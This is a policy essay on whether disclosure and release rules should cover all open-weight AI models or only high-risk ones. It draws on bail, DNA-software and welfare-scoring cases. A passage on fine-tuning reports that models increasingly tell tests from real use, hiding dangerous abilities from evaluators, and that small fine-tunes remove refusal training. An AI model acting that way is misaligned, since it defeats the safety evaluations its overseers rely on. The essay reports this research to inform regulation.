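# Disclosure and Release Rules for Open-Weight AI Models: Only High-Risk Models, or All of Them?

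## What a release rule can require, and which models it can cover

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output. Some companies publish them, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. Others keep them private and let customers use the model only through an app or a programming interface, which is how Anthropic offers Claude. A release rule is a legal duty that applies when a developer makes a model available. It can require the developer to document the model, disclose it, test it, seek permission for it or withhold it.

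Legislators writing a release rule must decide what developers have to do and which models the rule covers. A targeted rule covers only some models, selected by use, capability, training compute or size of developer. A general rule covers every model in a broad category, whatever its risk. Supporters of the two approaches disagree partly because people use "high-risk" to describe two very different kinds of model.

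### Weights, and what happens once they are public

Most downloadable models are only open-weight, though people often call any downloadable model "open-source". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's Llama models as an example. Meta publishes the weights and the code for running them, but not the code for training them, and its licence restricts what users may do.

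An open-source model, in the ordinary sense, comes with a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, sets a stricter test for AI. Users must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few models meet this test. The Apertus family aims at full openness, and *Apertus* (2025) describes a release that includes source code, intermediate versions of the model and scripts for reproducing the training data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which presents its successor, reports that such models are increasingly rare and still less capable than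 open-weight ones. A legal exemption for "open-source" models would therefore cover nearly every downloadable model under the loose meaning of the term, but almost none under the strict one.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, object to dividing AI systems into open and closed, because a developer can open or close the training data, source code, weights, standing instructions and operating records separately. They criticize policymakers for looking at weights alone. That criticism is fair when the aim is accountability, since an outsider can learn little about the training data from the weights. But weights matter most when the concern is misuse, because a person needs them to run the model and change it.

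The usual way to change an open-weight model is fine-tuning, further training that alters a finished model's behaviour at a small part of the original cost. A downstream developer, meaning someone who builds on or modifies another developer's model, can fine-tune a general model for a minority language or for medical note-taking. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reviews evidence that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write the examples. It also describes attempts to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and how other researchers defeated leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.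 Users can even weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune on harmless data.

Keeping hazardous material out of the training data works better against hostile fine-tuning than adding defences afterwards. Bengio and colleagues put it at ten times as effective, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. It also doesn't help when a user supplies the missing information in the prompt.

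A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. In a 2024 report, the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, gave the example of Mixtral 8x7B. The French company Mistral released this model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass copies directly to one another and no single party is in control. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their own copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can pass it on.

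Monitoring fails for a related reason. People run open-weight models on their own or rented machines, so the developer cannot see their requests, cut off an abuser or make anyone install a corrected version. A hospital may choose an open-weight model for this privacy, so that patient records never leave the building. A little control remains, because the largest models need data-centre hardware, which limits who can run them and gives the authorities a business to approach. Users find ways round the safeguards on closed models too, but a regulator can order the owner to repair or withdraw a closed model after release. With open weights, most of what a regulator can usefully ask of the developer has to come before publication.

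### Five things a rule can demand

The lightest requirement is documentation. A model card describes a model's technical details, intended uses and test results, and a data sheet describes its training data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts prepared for the state's governor, argues that such duties cost companies little because they already produce much of the information for internal use. It would let developers describe risks publicly in general terms and disclose specific vulnerabilities first to those who can fix them. It also concedes that transparency alone gives no redress to people a model has harmed.

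A rule can go further and require the developer to give weights or code to a particular party, such as a regulator, an auditor or a person the software has scored. The recipient can then check the developer's statements instead of trusting them. Tse and colleagues consider this kind of access necessary for auditing open-weight models. An auditor who can only question the model learns how badly it behaved on those questions, whereas one with the weights can alter the model and find out how badly it could behave. A defendant's expert needs access to learn which facts went into the score, how much each one counted and whether the program contains mistakes. In both cases the developer can keep its trade secrets from competitors.

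Publishing the weights to everyone is a different demand, although debates about "transparency" often treat the two as one. It is the only one of the five whose effects a later amendment cannot undo. It can also leave much about the model undisclosed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can rebuild a model from its weights without the training code and data. A legislature can require publication or encourage it by reducing the other duties on open models.

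Before releasing a closed model, its owner can test it as customers will use it, with its filters switched on. For open weights, Tse and colleagues want developers to fine-tune the model for harm, as an attacker would, measure what it can then do, and compare the result with what people can already get from other models and tools. This comparison gives the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing technology poses. Their framework then sorts models into three zones, with full release for the safest, staged or restricted release for the middle group, and no release for the rest. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 in stages, first letting vetted security partners examine the model, then offering wider access through an interface, and finally publishing the weights. However, Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use,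 so a dangerous ability may go undetected until after release.

The strictest release rule is licensing, under which a developer may not release a model until an authority approves it. The United States came close to this in June 2026 through export law. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. It could do this because the models were closed. If it had published the weights, it could not have disabled the copies that people had already downloaded.

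### Ways to draw the scope

A rule can select models by use, covering critical-use models, which help decide matters such as bail, benefits or medical care, whatever their general capability. This fits the harm closely, but the developer of an open-weight model often doesn't know how people use it, so the duty usually has to fall on the organisation that deploys it. It also matters who decides whether a use counts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a New York rule that let companies judge whether it applied to them and, as a result, many did nothing.

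A release rule can cover models based on their capabilities, as measured by tests of, for example, how well a model finds flaws in software. This is the most direct criterion if the aim is to prevent cyberattacks. But developers learn the results only after training, which is too late for any duty concerning the training itself, and experts disagree about which tests to trust.

A developer's size is easier to establish. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, California counts a developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, as "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. A revenue threshold spares start-ups, but it is a poor guide to danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against relying on ordinary measures of company size. DeepSeek was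 a small company when it produced a hugely influential model, and a big firm in another industry may only be trying AI out.

Some rules depend on the licence, or on openness itself, usually by exempting models under an open licence. For example, in August 2026, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models leaves out open-weight models by US companies. Such an exemption removes from review the releases that no one can take back. Licence terms are also a weak safeguard. Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

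Finally, a legislature can cover all models of a broad kind regardless of risk, such as all models that generate text or images for the public. Lawyers may still argue over what counts as a model, but they won't need to argue over how dangerous it is.

### Counting training compute

Most laws on frontier models so far have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give the standard estimate:

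C = 6ND

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers split their text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works back through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more. For models that use only part of their network for any given token, N counts only the parameters in use.

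PPC Land, in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, reports an example from the European Commission, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is three-quarters of 10²³ FLOP, the figure the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. The formula leaves out some details of how language models process long texts, but the error is small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a full calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 6% more.

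Training compute appeals to legislators because developers can calculate it before training starts and outsiders, such as the company renting out the chips, may be able to check it. But it is a crude measure of danger, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, and models now gain much of their strength from computing done while they answer, which a training figure does not capture. Erben and colleagues would therefore use a threshold only to find the ten to twenty most advanced models, and would keep raising it as training runs grow. LawAI, a legal research institute, likewise calls compute an excellent "initial filter" and would add tests of capability. Even an accurate compute filter would catch only models that are risky because they are powerful.

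### Two meanings of "high-risk"

A program that scores defendants for bail is high-risk because of the decision it informs. A judge reads the score, and a wrong one can keep a person in jail. The program may be a short statistical formula that took almost no compute to produce and can do nothing else. Disclosure lets defendants look for errors and contest them, and it gives a stranger who downloads the formula little power to hurt anyone.

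A model that can assist a cyberattack is high-risk because of its capability, even before anyone has chosen a use for it. The danger grows with the number of people who can run the model without supervision, so publishing the weights may itself be the hazard. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. Tse and colleagues note that defenders can also benefit, by adapting open-weight models and running them on their own systems to find and repair flaws. Whether a particular release does more harm than good depends on which side uses it faster, and that is hard to know beforehand.

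The two meanings thus imply opposite answers to the central question of openness, and they also call for different scopes. A compute threshold will never cover the bail formula, and a list of sensitive uses will not cover a powerful model on the day its developer publishes it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, argues that rules on the most advanced models could make up for shortcomings in rules at the point of use. It is responding to the common argument that governments should regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. If most companies come to depend on a handful of models, a fault in one spreads to the companies that rely on it, much as with the largest banks, which governments regulate at source. This is a good argument for addressing capability risks and shared faults through rules on advanced models, but such rules would not help the defendant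 if the program that caused the harm is not advanced.

One model can be high-risk in both senses. If a benefits office fine-tunes a frontier open-weight model to score claimants, any duty to test the model for cyber capability before release falls on the original developer, and any duty to explain the scores falls on the office.

### The case for each kind of rule

The argument for targeted rules starts from how much models differ. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. A large company can afford hostile fine-tuning tests, but a university group may find it cheaper not to publish, which would deprive other researchers of a harmless model. Regulators also have limited capacity. Erben and colleagues warned that, on aggressive projections, hundreds of models could pass the EU's threshold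 for its heaviest duties by 2026, each needing expert attention. Tse and colleagues confine their framework to models near the frontier, to focus effort where a release matters most and spare the rest of the open ecosystem. The argument assumes that legislators can tell in advance which models are dangerous and that general duties drive small developers away. Experience with actual laws can test both assumptions.

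Supporters of general rules doubt the first of those claims. Risk rises gradually, but a threshold applies at a single point, so a model just under it is exempt from duties that apply to a nearly identical model just over it. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a theoretical model to argue that the advantage of very large systems will shrink, in which case limits on compute may not stop frontier abilities from becoming widely available. The California Legislature wrote *California SB 53* (2025) for frontier models, but accepted in it that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risk in the future. The NTIA observed that evidence of a risk may appear only after a model is released, which is too late for open weights. A common duty would also produce comparable information. Özcan and colleagues wrote that, as of 2025, one company could freely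 publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. How far these arguments support a general rule depends on what the rule requires. Every developer can write a model card, but no authority could test or license all of the more than 200,000 text-generation models that Hugging Face already hosted in 2025.

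## Software used in criminal cases: Idaho, New Jersey and New York

Criminal courts relied on statistical software long before anyone published the weights of a large language model. Some programs estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing, and others calculate how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Both kinds are critical-use models. Many states buy these tools from private companies. Carlson (2023) objects that the companies can withhold their formulas from defendants by calling them trade secrets, meaning valuable business information that its owner keeps confidential.

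### Idaho's law

In 2019 Idaho became the first US state to pass a law specifically on transparency in pretrial risk assessment, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). The law took effect that July. According to Counsel Stack's *Idaho Code § 19-1910* (2026), the public may inspect, audit and test all documents, data and records the builder used to build or validate a tool, along with continuing records and written policies on its use. A party to a criminal case in which the court considered a score may also review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's result.

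According to the text that FindLaw reproduces, the law bars both the builder and the user of a tool from citing trade secrets or other intellectual property, the usual objection, to block discovery of these materials in a criminal or civil case. Discovery is the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

The original bill, Idaho Legislature's *H0118* (2019), barred trade-secret claims only in criminal cases, but it also required the state to validate a tool as free of bias before using it and to publish the results. Its sponsor, writing in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, described that requirement as part of the plan. The enacted section has no such requirement, so builders in Idaho must open their records, but someone else has to check them for bias.

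This is a targeted rule based on how a tool is used. It applies equally to a points table on paper and a neural network, regardless of the developer's size.

### Scoring a defendant by hand

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a good test of how much publication helps a defendant, because its formula is public. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. The PSA uses nine facts about a person to predict failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists all the points it assigns.

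Take an invented defendant, aged 30, who had another charge pending when the police arrested him. He has one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanour. He missed one hearing last year and none before that. Four of the nine facts count towards his failure-to-appear score:

| Factor | Possible points | This defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Charge pending at the time of arrest | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 0 or 1 | 1 |
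| Missed hearings in the past two years | 0 for none, 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 2 |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 7 | 4 |

A second table converts the total to a score from 1 to 6. A total of 3 or 4 becomes a 4, so his score is 4.

He can now check that score against the court's records. If a clerk entered the missed hearing twice, his points for recent absences would rise from 2 to 4, his total from 4 to 6, and his score from 4 to 5, so the mistake would be well worth contesting. If a court had already dismissed the pending charge, correcting the record would cut his total to 3 but leave his score at 4. His lawyer can work this out in a minute, and can also see that his age affects the score for new arrests but not this one.

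Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits officials from scoring by hand, to avoid human error, but requires every report to list the person's result on each factor as well as the three scores. The defendant therefore gets both the formula and the inputs.

The tables give one recent missed hearing twice the points of a conviction, and the only explanation is that points reflect how strongly each factor relates to the outcome. An outsider would need the underlying cases to test that, and Idaho's law would make them available for any tool it covers. The tables also do not show the probability of missing court for a score of 4. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, each locality writes its own policy matching scores to release conditions, so the same score may lead to different conditions in different places.

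### Loomis, and Rudin's alternative

The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted much less disclosure in State v. Loomis (2016). Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after the trial judge saw a report with his scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. Its developer treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the tool produced it. The court disagreed, reasoning that he could check the answers fed into the tool, which came from public records and from Loomis himself, and that the score had not determined the sentence. It allowed judges to keep using COMPAS if they did not treat the score as decisive and the report warned them about the tool's limits, including the secret weighting.

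In the PSA example, this would mean showing the defendant his four answers and his final score, but not the points. He could still spot the clerk's mistake, but he would not know whether it mattered, and he could not find a mistake in the formula. Outsiders can discover some faults without the formula. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding by the news organisation ProPublica that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals more often than white ones. But such a finding takes records on thousands of people, which no single defendant has.

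Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in a journal in 2019) that courts need not accept this. She objects to the common practice of building a model nobody can follow and then adding a second model to explain it. The explanation is only an approximation. If it matched the original in every case, the original would be unnecessary, and where the two differ, the explanation misleads the person relying on it. She wants developers to start with models that people can follow.

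Rudin denies that simple models are generally less accurate on the kind of data courts hold, such as ages and counts of past offences. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and number of prior offences about as accurately as COMPAS. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, goes further and questions whether any high-stakes decision needs a black box. It uses that term both for models too complicated to understand and for models that are merely proprietary. The difference matters for a release rule because disclosure ends secrecy but leaves a complicated model just as hard to understand.

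Her argument is very strong for bail, where a points table already works. It is harder to apply to DNA software, which must evaluate an enormous number of possible combinations.

### The undisclosed function in New York

Laboratories use this software when a sample contains traces from several people, or too little DNA for an analyst to interpret by eye. The program reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

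E is the data from the sample. Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the defendant contributed to the sample, and Hd is the defence's hypothesis that the defendant did not. A ratio of 1,000 means the data are a thousand times more probable if the defendant contributed. A ratio below 1 supports the defence's hypothesis.

New York City's medical examiner developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 to 2017, according to ProPublica. For years the office successfully opposed requests for the program's source code. In July 2016, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the office to give the code to one defendant's experts under a protective order, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. A protective order lets named people examine confidential material for a case but not pass it on.

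The experts found an undisclosed function. FST calculates a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiplies the results. The function deleted a locus if the frequencies of the genetic variants found there added up to at least 97% in any of four reference populations. Almost anyone would fit the evidence at such a locus, so it usually adds little. But a defendant who did not fit would lose evidence in their favour. If the other loci multiplied to 500 and this one contributed 0.1, the true ratio would be 50, which the office called "moderate" support for the prosecution. Without the locus, it would be 500, or "strong" support.

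The office had added the function in 2011, after the state's forensic science commission approved the program, and did not tell the commission. An official at the office later swore that the change had not affected the method. Matthews and colleagues tested this claim by running FST with the function on and off on the office's own validation samples. The function deleted data in 104 of the 439 samples, or 23.7%.

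The effect on the results was much smaller. In 28,000 comparisons with people who had not contributed to the samples, the office's verbal description of the evidence changed in 115, or 0.4%. The paper concludes that the function skewed results towards wrongly including innocent people. But its tables show that FST wrongly pointed to a non-contributor 23 times with the function on and 23 times with it off. The errors were somewhat stronger with it on, with nine reaching "moderate" support or higher, compared with five when it was off. The researchers, who included defence lawyers and an expert who often testifies for defendants, found no sign that anyone had deliberately tried to harm the defence.

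They could run this test and measure what the function did only because the code had become public. In 2017 Caproni lifted the protective order at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that the news organisation then published the code online. One defence team had learned of the function under the protective order, but lawyers in other cases found out about it only after the code was published.

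### Access under a protective order in New Jersey

FST became a central precedent in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). After a fatal shooting in Jersey City, the police recovered a revolver and a ski mask. Analysts could not interpret the DNA on the gun with traditional methods, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company, whose TrueAllele program linked Pickett to the gun. His lawyers asked for the program's source code before cross-examining the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, at a hearing on whether the method was reliable enough for trial.

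Cybergenetics offered to let the defence expert read the code, but only under supervision, with handwritten notes and an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. Perlin himself estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to get through the program's 170,000 lines. The trial judge still refused to order broader access.

The appeal court reversed that decision and held that a defendant who shows a particular need may have the source code and the records of its design, testing, bugs and changes, under a suitable protective order. Judges must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. The court left the exact terms to the trial judge, but it noted that a model order for patent disputes in northern California imposes no automatic payment,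 even though a leak in those disputes could be very expensive.

Loomis was challenging a sentence, and judges may consider many kinds of information at sentencing, whereas Pickett was challenging evidence that the prosecution still had to show was reliable. But the two courts also disagreed about what a fair chance to object requires. The Wisconsin court let a defendant check the program's inputs, while the New Jersey court let a defendant examine how the program turned inputs into an answer.

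### The vendors' replies

Perlin argued that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors could profit from his code. In Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021), he warned that releasing confidential code "can wreck an innovative company". This is a serious argument against publication, which the court had not ordered. The commercial risk is much smaller under a protective order that excludes anyone with an interest in a competing product. The objection applies more strongly to Idaho's rule, which opens a builder's records to everyone.

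The vendors' second reply is that testing, not reading code, establishes reliability. Cybergenetics publishes its methods, lets defendants run TrueAllele for free, and pointed to more than thirty validation studies. Prosecutors added that testing, not code review, had found the known problems in FST and in STRmix, a rival program. The appeal court agreed about STRmix, and STRmix (2021) complained that some statements about its product in the case were wrong.

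The court still found the studies insufficient. Of the seven that had passed peer review, Perlin had written six and advised on the other. None checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method. A laboratory can also mix DNA from known people and see whether the program identifies them, but no one has an independent figure for how large the likelihood ratio should be. If TrueAllele reported 40,000 when a sound calculation would give 4,000, the result would still pass the test. FST had passed its validation study too, but examining its code showed where to look for a fault, and later testing showed how much the fault mattered.

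Access to code does not guarantee a useful review. In a later New Jersey case, *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), defence experts examined STRmix's code under a protective order. Nathaniel Adams, who had worked on FST and Pickett, had three days and could not get a working copy running. The judge criticised him for not asking the developers for help or telling the court. A second expert, Paul Martin, found the code professional and well written, though he only skimmed most of it and was not looking for bugs. He noticed that the older version lacked a safeguard against numbers too large for the space allotted to them. The judge admitted the evidence after twelve days of testimony and argument. This is a good outcome for a disclosure rule, because the rule is meant to let the defence check the code, whatever it finds.

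### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert's methods to be reliable, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers a program's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would cover such machine-generated evidence. Its first version, quoted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, applied Rule 702's reliability standards to this evidence and exempted simple scientific instruments.

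Public comments were mixed, and in May 2026 the evidence rules committee decided not to move ahead yet. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, presents a new draft that refers to "artificial intelligence" and requires notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the result. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the parent committee sent the proposal back in June for revision and more study. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the committee planned a small conference on the proposal for the autumn, and the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant. The rule remains a draft in late 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put its earliest possible start more than three years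 away.

Even then it would do little for the defendants in this section. It governs whether a court may admit evidence and does not require anyone to disclose code or weights. It would not have applied in Pickett's case, because an expert presented the TrueAllele results. The federal evidence rules also mostly do not apply to bail and sentencing hearings, where judges use risk scores.

### A model with billions of weights

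Code review worked for FST because a person had written the rule about 97%, and another person could find it. A large language model has no such line of code to find, because training sets its weights and a single answer may depend on a vast number of them. Reading a model's 7 billion weights at one per second would take about 220 years, and would still not show why the model had rated a defendant as high-risk.

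Running the model would be more useful. An expert with the weights could change one fact in the defendant's file, such as the pending charge, and see whether the answer changed, much as Matthews and colleagues switched off one function. The expert would need the exact version the court used, including any fine-tuning, and the instructions, settings and records that went into the answer. If the court's tool used an unmodified open-weight model, the expert could download the weights without anyone's permission but would still need a court order for the rest. With a closed model, the expert would probably have to run the tests on the company's computers. In either case, the tests would show which facts changed the score but would not give the defendant a formula to check by hand. The same limitation applies to models that score welfare claimants.

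Idaho's law would be difficult for such a model to satisfy. If a county fine-tuned an open-weight model to score defendants, the records used "to build" the tool could, on a literal reading, include the original training data, which most open-weight developers do not publish. The county would then have to choose one of the few fully open models or use no model. For bail, it could use a points table instead. For tasks that a short formula cannot perform, a court would have to decide whether testing the model is enough.

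## Models that score welfare claimants and other public decisions: Canada, France and the Dutch cities

Benefits agencies score far more people than criminal courts do. An agency can run a model over every household it pays and send officials to check the files with the highest scores. The people in those files often don't know they have been scored, and they have no trial where they could ask for the model. They depend on a law that makes the agency disclose it, or on an outsider who persuades the agency to. The models are usually small, but the EU AI Act classes those that decide eligibility for public benefits as high-risk because of their use.

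### Canada's graded directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments that use a system to make an administrative decision about a person, or an assessment that feeds into one. According to the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), this includes deciding who qualifies for a benefit and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The directive defines such a system as any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, from simple rules to neural networks. A department must comply even if it bought or downloaded the model. The directive covers systems that affect real people, so a developer who only publishes a model has no duties under it. It does not cover the provinces, which run most social assistance.

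Before using a system, the department fills in a questionnaire that places the system in one of four levels. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The risk score as a share of 169 sets the level: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

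Suppose a model for screening benefit claims scores 90 for risk. That is 53% of the maximum, so the model is in Level III. If the department also scores 62 for precautions, just over 80% of the maximum, the model's risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the model drops to Level II.

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table below follows the draft that led to the amendment, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so the final wording may differ in places.

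| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice wherever the service is offered | As Level I | Notice must also point to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works, including its data and criteria | Also individual reasons for anyone refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
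| Expert review | None | At least one expert, with the review or a summary published | As Level II | At least two experts |
| Human role | System may decide alone, but staff can override it | As Level I | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

In the example, dropping a level would let the department's model decide claims without a person. That may be reasonable if the precautions are good, but the department awards the points itself. Under the tool's instructions, officials also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that hasn't investigated a risk can get a lower score than one that has. The main safeguard is that the department must post the completed questionnaire on a government website before it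 starts using the system, and anyone can then dispute the answers.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps to manage employment-insurance work show a risk score of 30, which put it in Level I, the lowest. Under the earlier rules, the department therefore did not have to notify claimants or get an expert review. The 2024 draft requires notice at every level. From Level II, it also requires departments to explain a refusal by giving the main factors, for example the weights of some of them, and how officials used the result. This is close to what a defendant gets from the Public Safety Assessment. However, the duty applies to refusals and regulatory action, so someone whom a model merely picks out for a check may get no individual explanation.

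### Source code in Canada and the United States

The 2023 version of the directive required departments to release custom source code that the government owned, unless the code processed highly classified data or would be exempt under access-to-information law. The 2024 review proposed deleting this requirement because the government had already withdrawn its general rule, so no other federal source code had to be released. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gave no example of harm from publication. The deletion almost certainly took effect. Subsection 6.2.6 used to contain the release requirement, but the current questionnaire cites it for the right to test proprietary systems, which matches the draft.

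The right to test is the more useful of the two when a company owns the model. The government must be able to examine every released version of the software for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and it may authorise outsiders to do so, but a claimant has no equivalent right. The draft also requires departments to keep every released version, so an expert can examine the one used in a disputed decision.

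The United States still requires federal agencies to share the custom AI code they use, including models and model weights, with one another. The rule is in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum also encourages agencies to publish this code as open-source software where practicable, with exceptions for matters such as security, privacy and contractual limits. The main purpose is to save money through reuse, but sharing a model also lets engineers at a second agency examine it and perhaps find mistakes.

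The sharing rule in M-25-21 is general, but the memorandum sets separate duties for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, complete an impact assessment, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum does not bind the states, which administer much of American welfare.

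### France's disclosure duty and CNAF

French law requires more disclosure, at least on paper. The Digital Republic Act of 2016 made source code an administrative document, which anyone may request from a public body. When an agency uses an algorithm to make a decision about an individual, it must say so, and on request it must explain the rules and how it applied them to that person. An implementing decree requires the explanation to cover the data used, the parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting. Larger public bodies must also publish the rules behind their main algorithms online.

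These duties apply across the public sector, to school-admissions formulas as well as fraud models. Exceptions include national defence, the security of information systems, trade secrets, and the detection and prevention of offences. An agency can easily argue that a fraud model falls under the last exception. It can also argue that choosing whom to check is not yet a "decision" about that person. The duties may therefore be weakest for fraud models, which claimants most need to see.

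The family-benefits agency CNAF has used a scoring model since the 2010s to help its local offices choose files to check. In December 2022, La Quadrature du Net (2022), a French digital-rights group, formally asked the agency for the complete list of inputs, with every threshold, and for the tables of regression results. The group complained that two documents it had received gave little or no information about the variables and their weights.

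Those tables matter because of how the model worked. It was a logistic regression, which turns facts about a household into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact, such as whether the household's income is below a certain level. Each w is the weight of that fact, and b is a starting value. A weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of the outcome, because e^0.7 is about 2, whereas a weight of 0.05 raises them by only 5%. A claimant who has the weights can work out which facts affected their score most, as with the points table for bail.

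CNAF eventually handed over versions it had used until 2018 but withheld the one then in use. The group analysed the old versions and reported in 2023 that low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised a household's score. The agency later confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

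In October 2024 a coalition took CNAF to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. By early 2026 the coalition had 25 member organisations and was asking for a ban, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026). In its legal brief, posted by the social workers' association ANAS, it argues mainly that the scoring is inherently indirect discrimination and, failing that, that some criteria discriminate directly. Households on income-tested benefits have to report more changes, so they may well receive more overpayments, and a model that predicts overpayments will pick them out even if nobody intended it to. Whether that justifies checking poor families more often is a legal and moral question, so the dispute is hard to settle by reading code.

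CNAF then changed course and published the source code of a new model on 15 January 2026, the month its offices began using it. Five days later, according to a court filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026), it filed a brief defending the secrecy of the disputed version's code and did not mention the publication. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, was not satisfied by the agency's reforms. Its *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), published in April, criticises the excessive targeting of some groups, the loose justification for treating them differently, and the poor evaluation of the effects on them.

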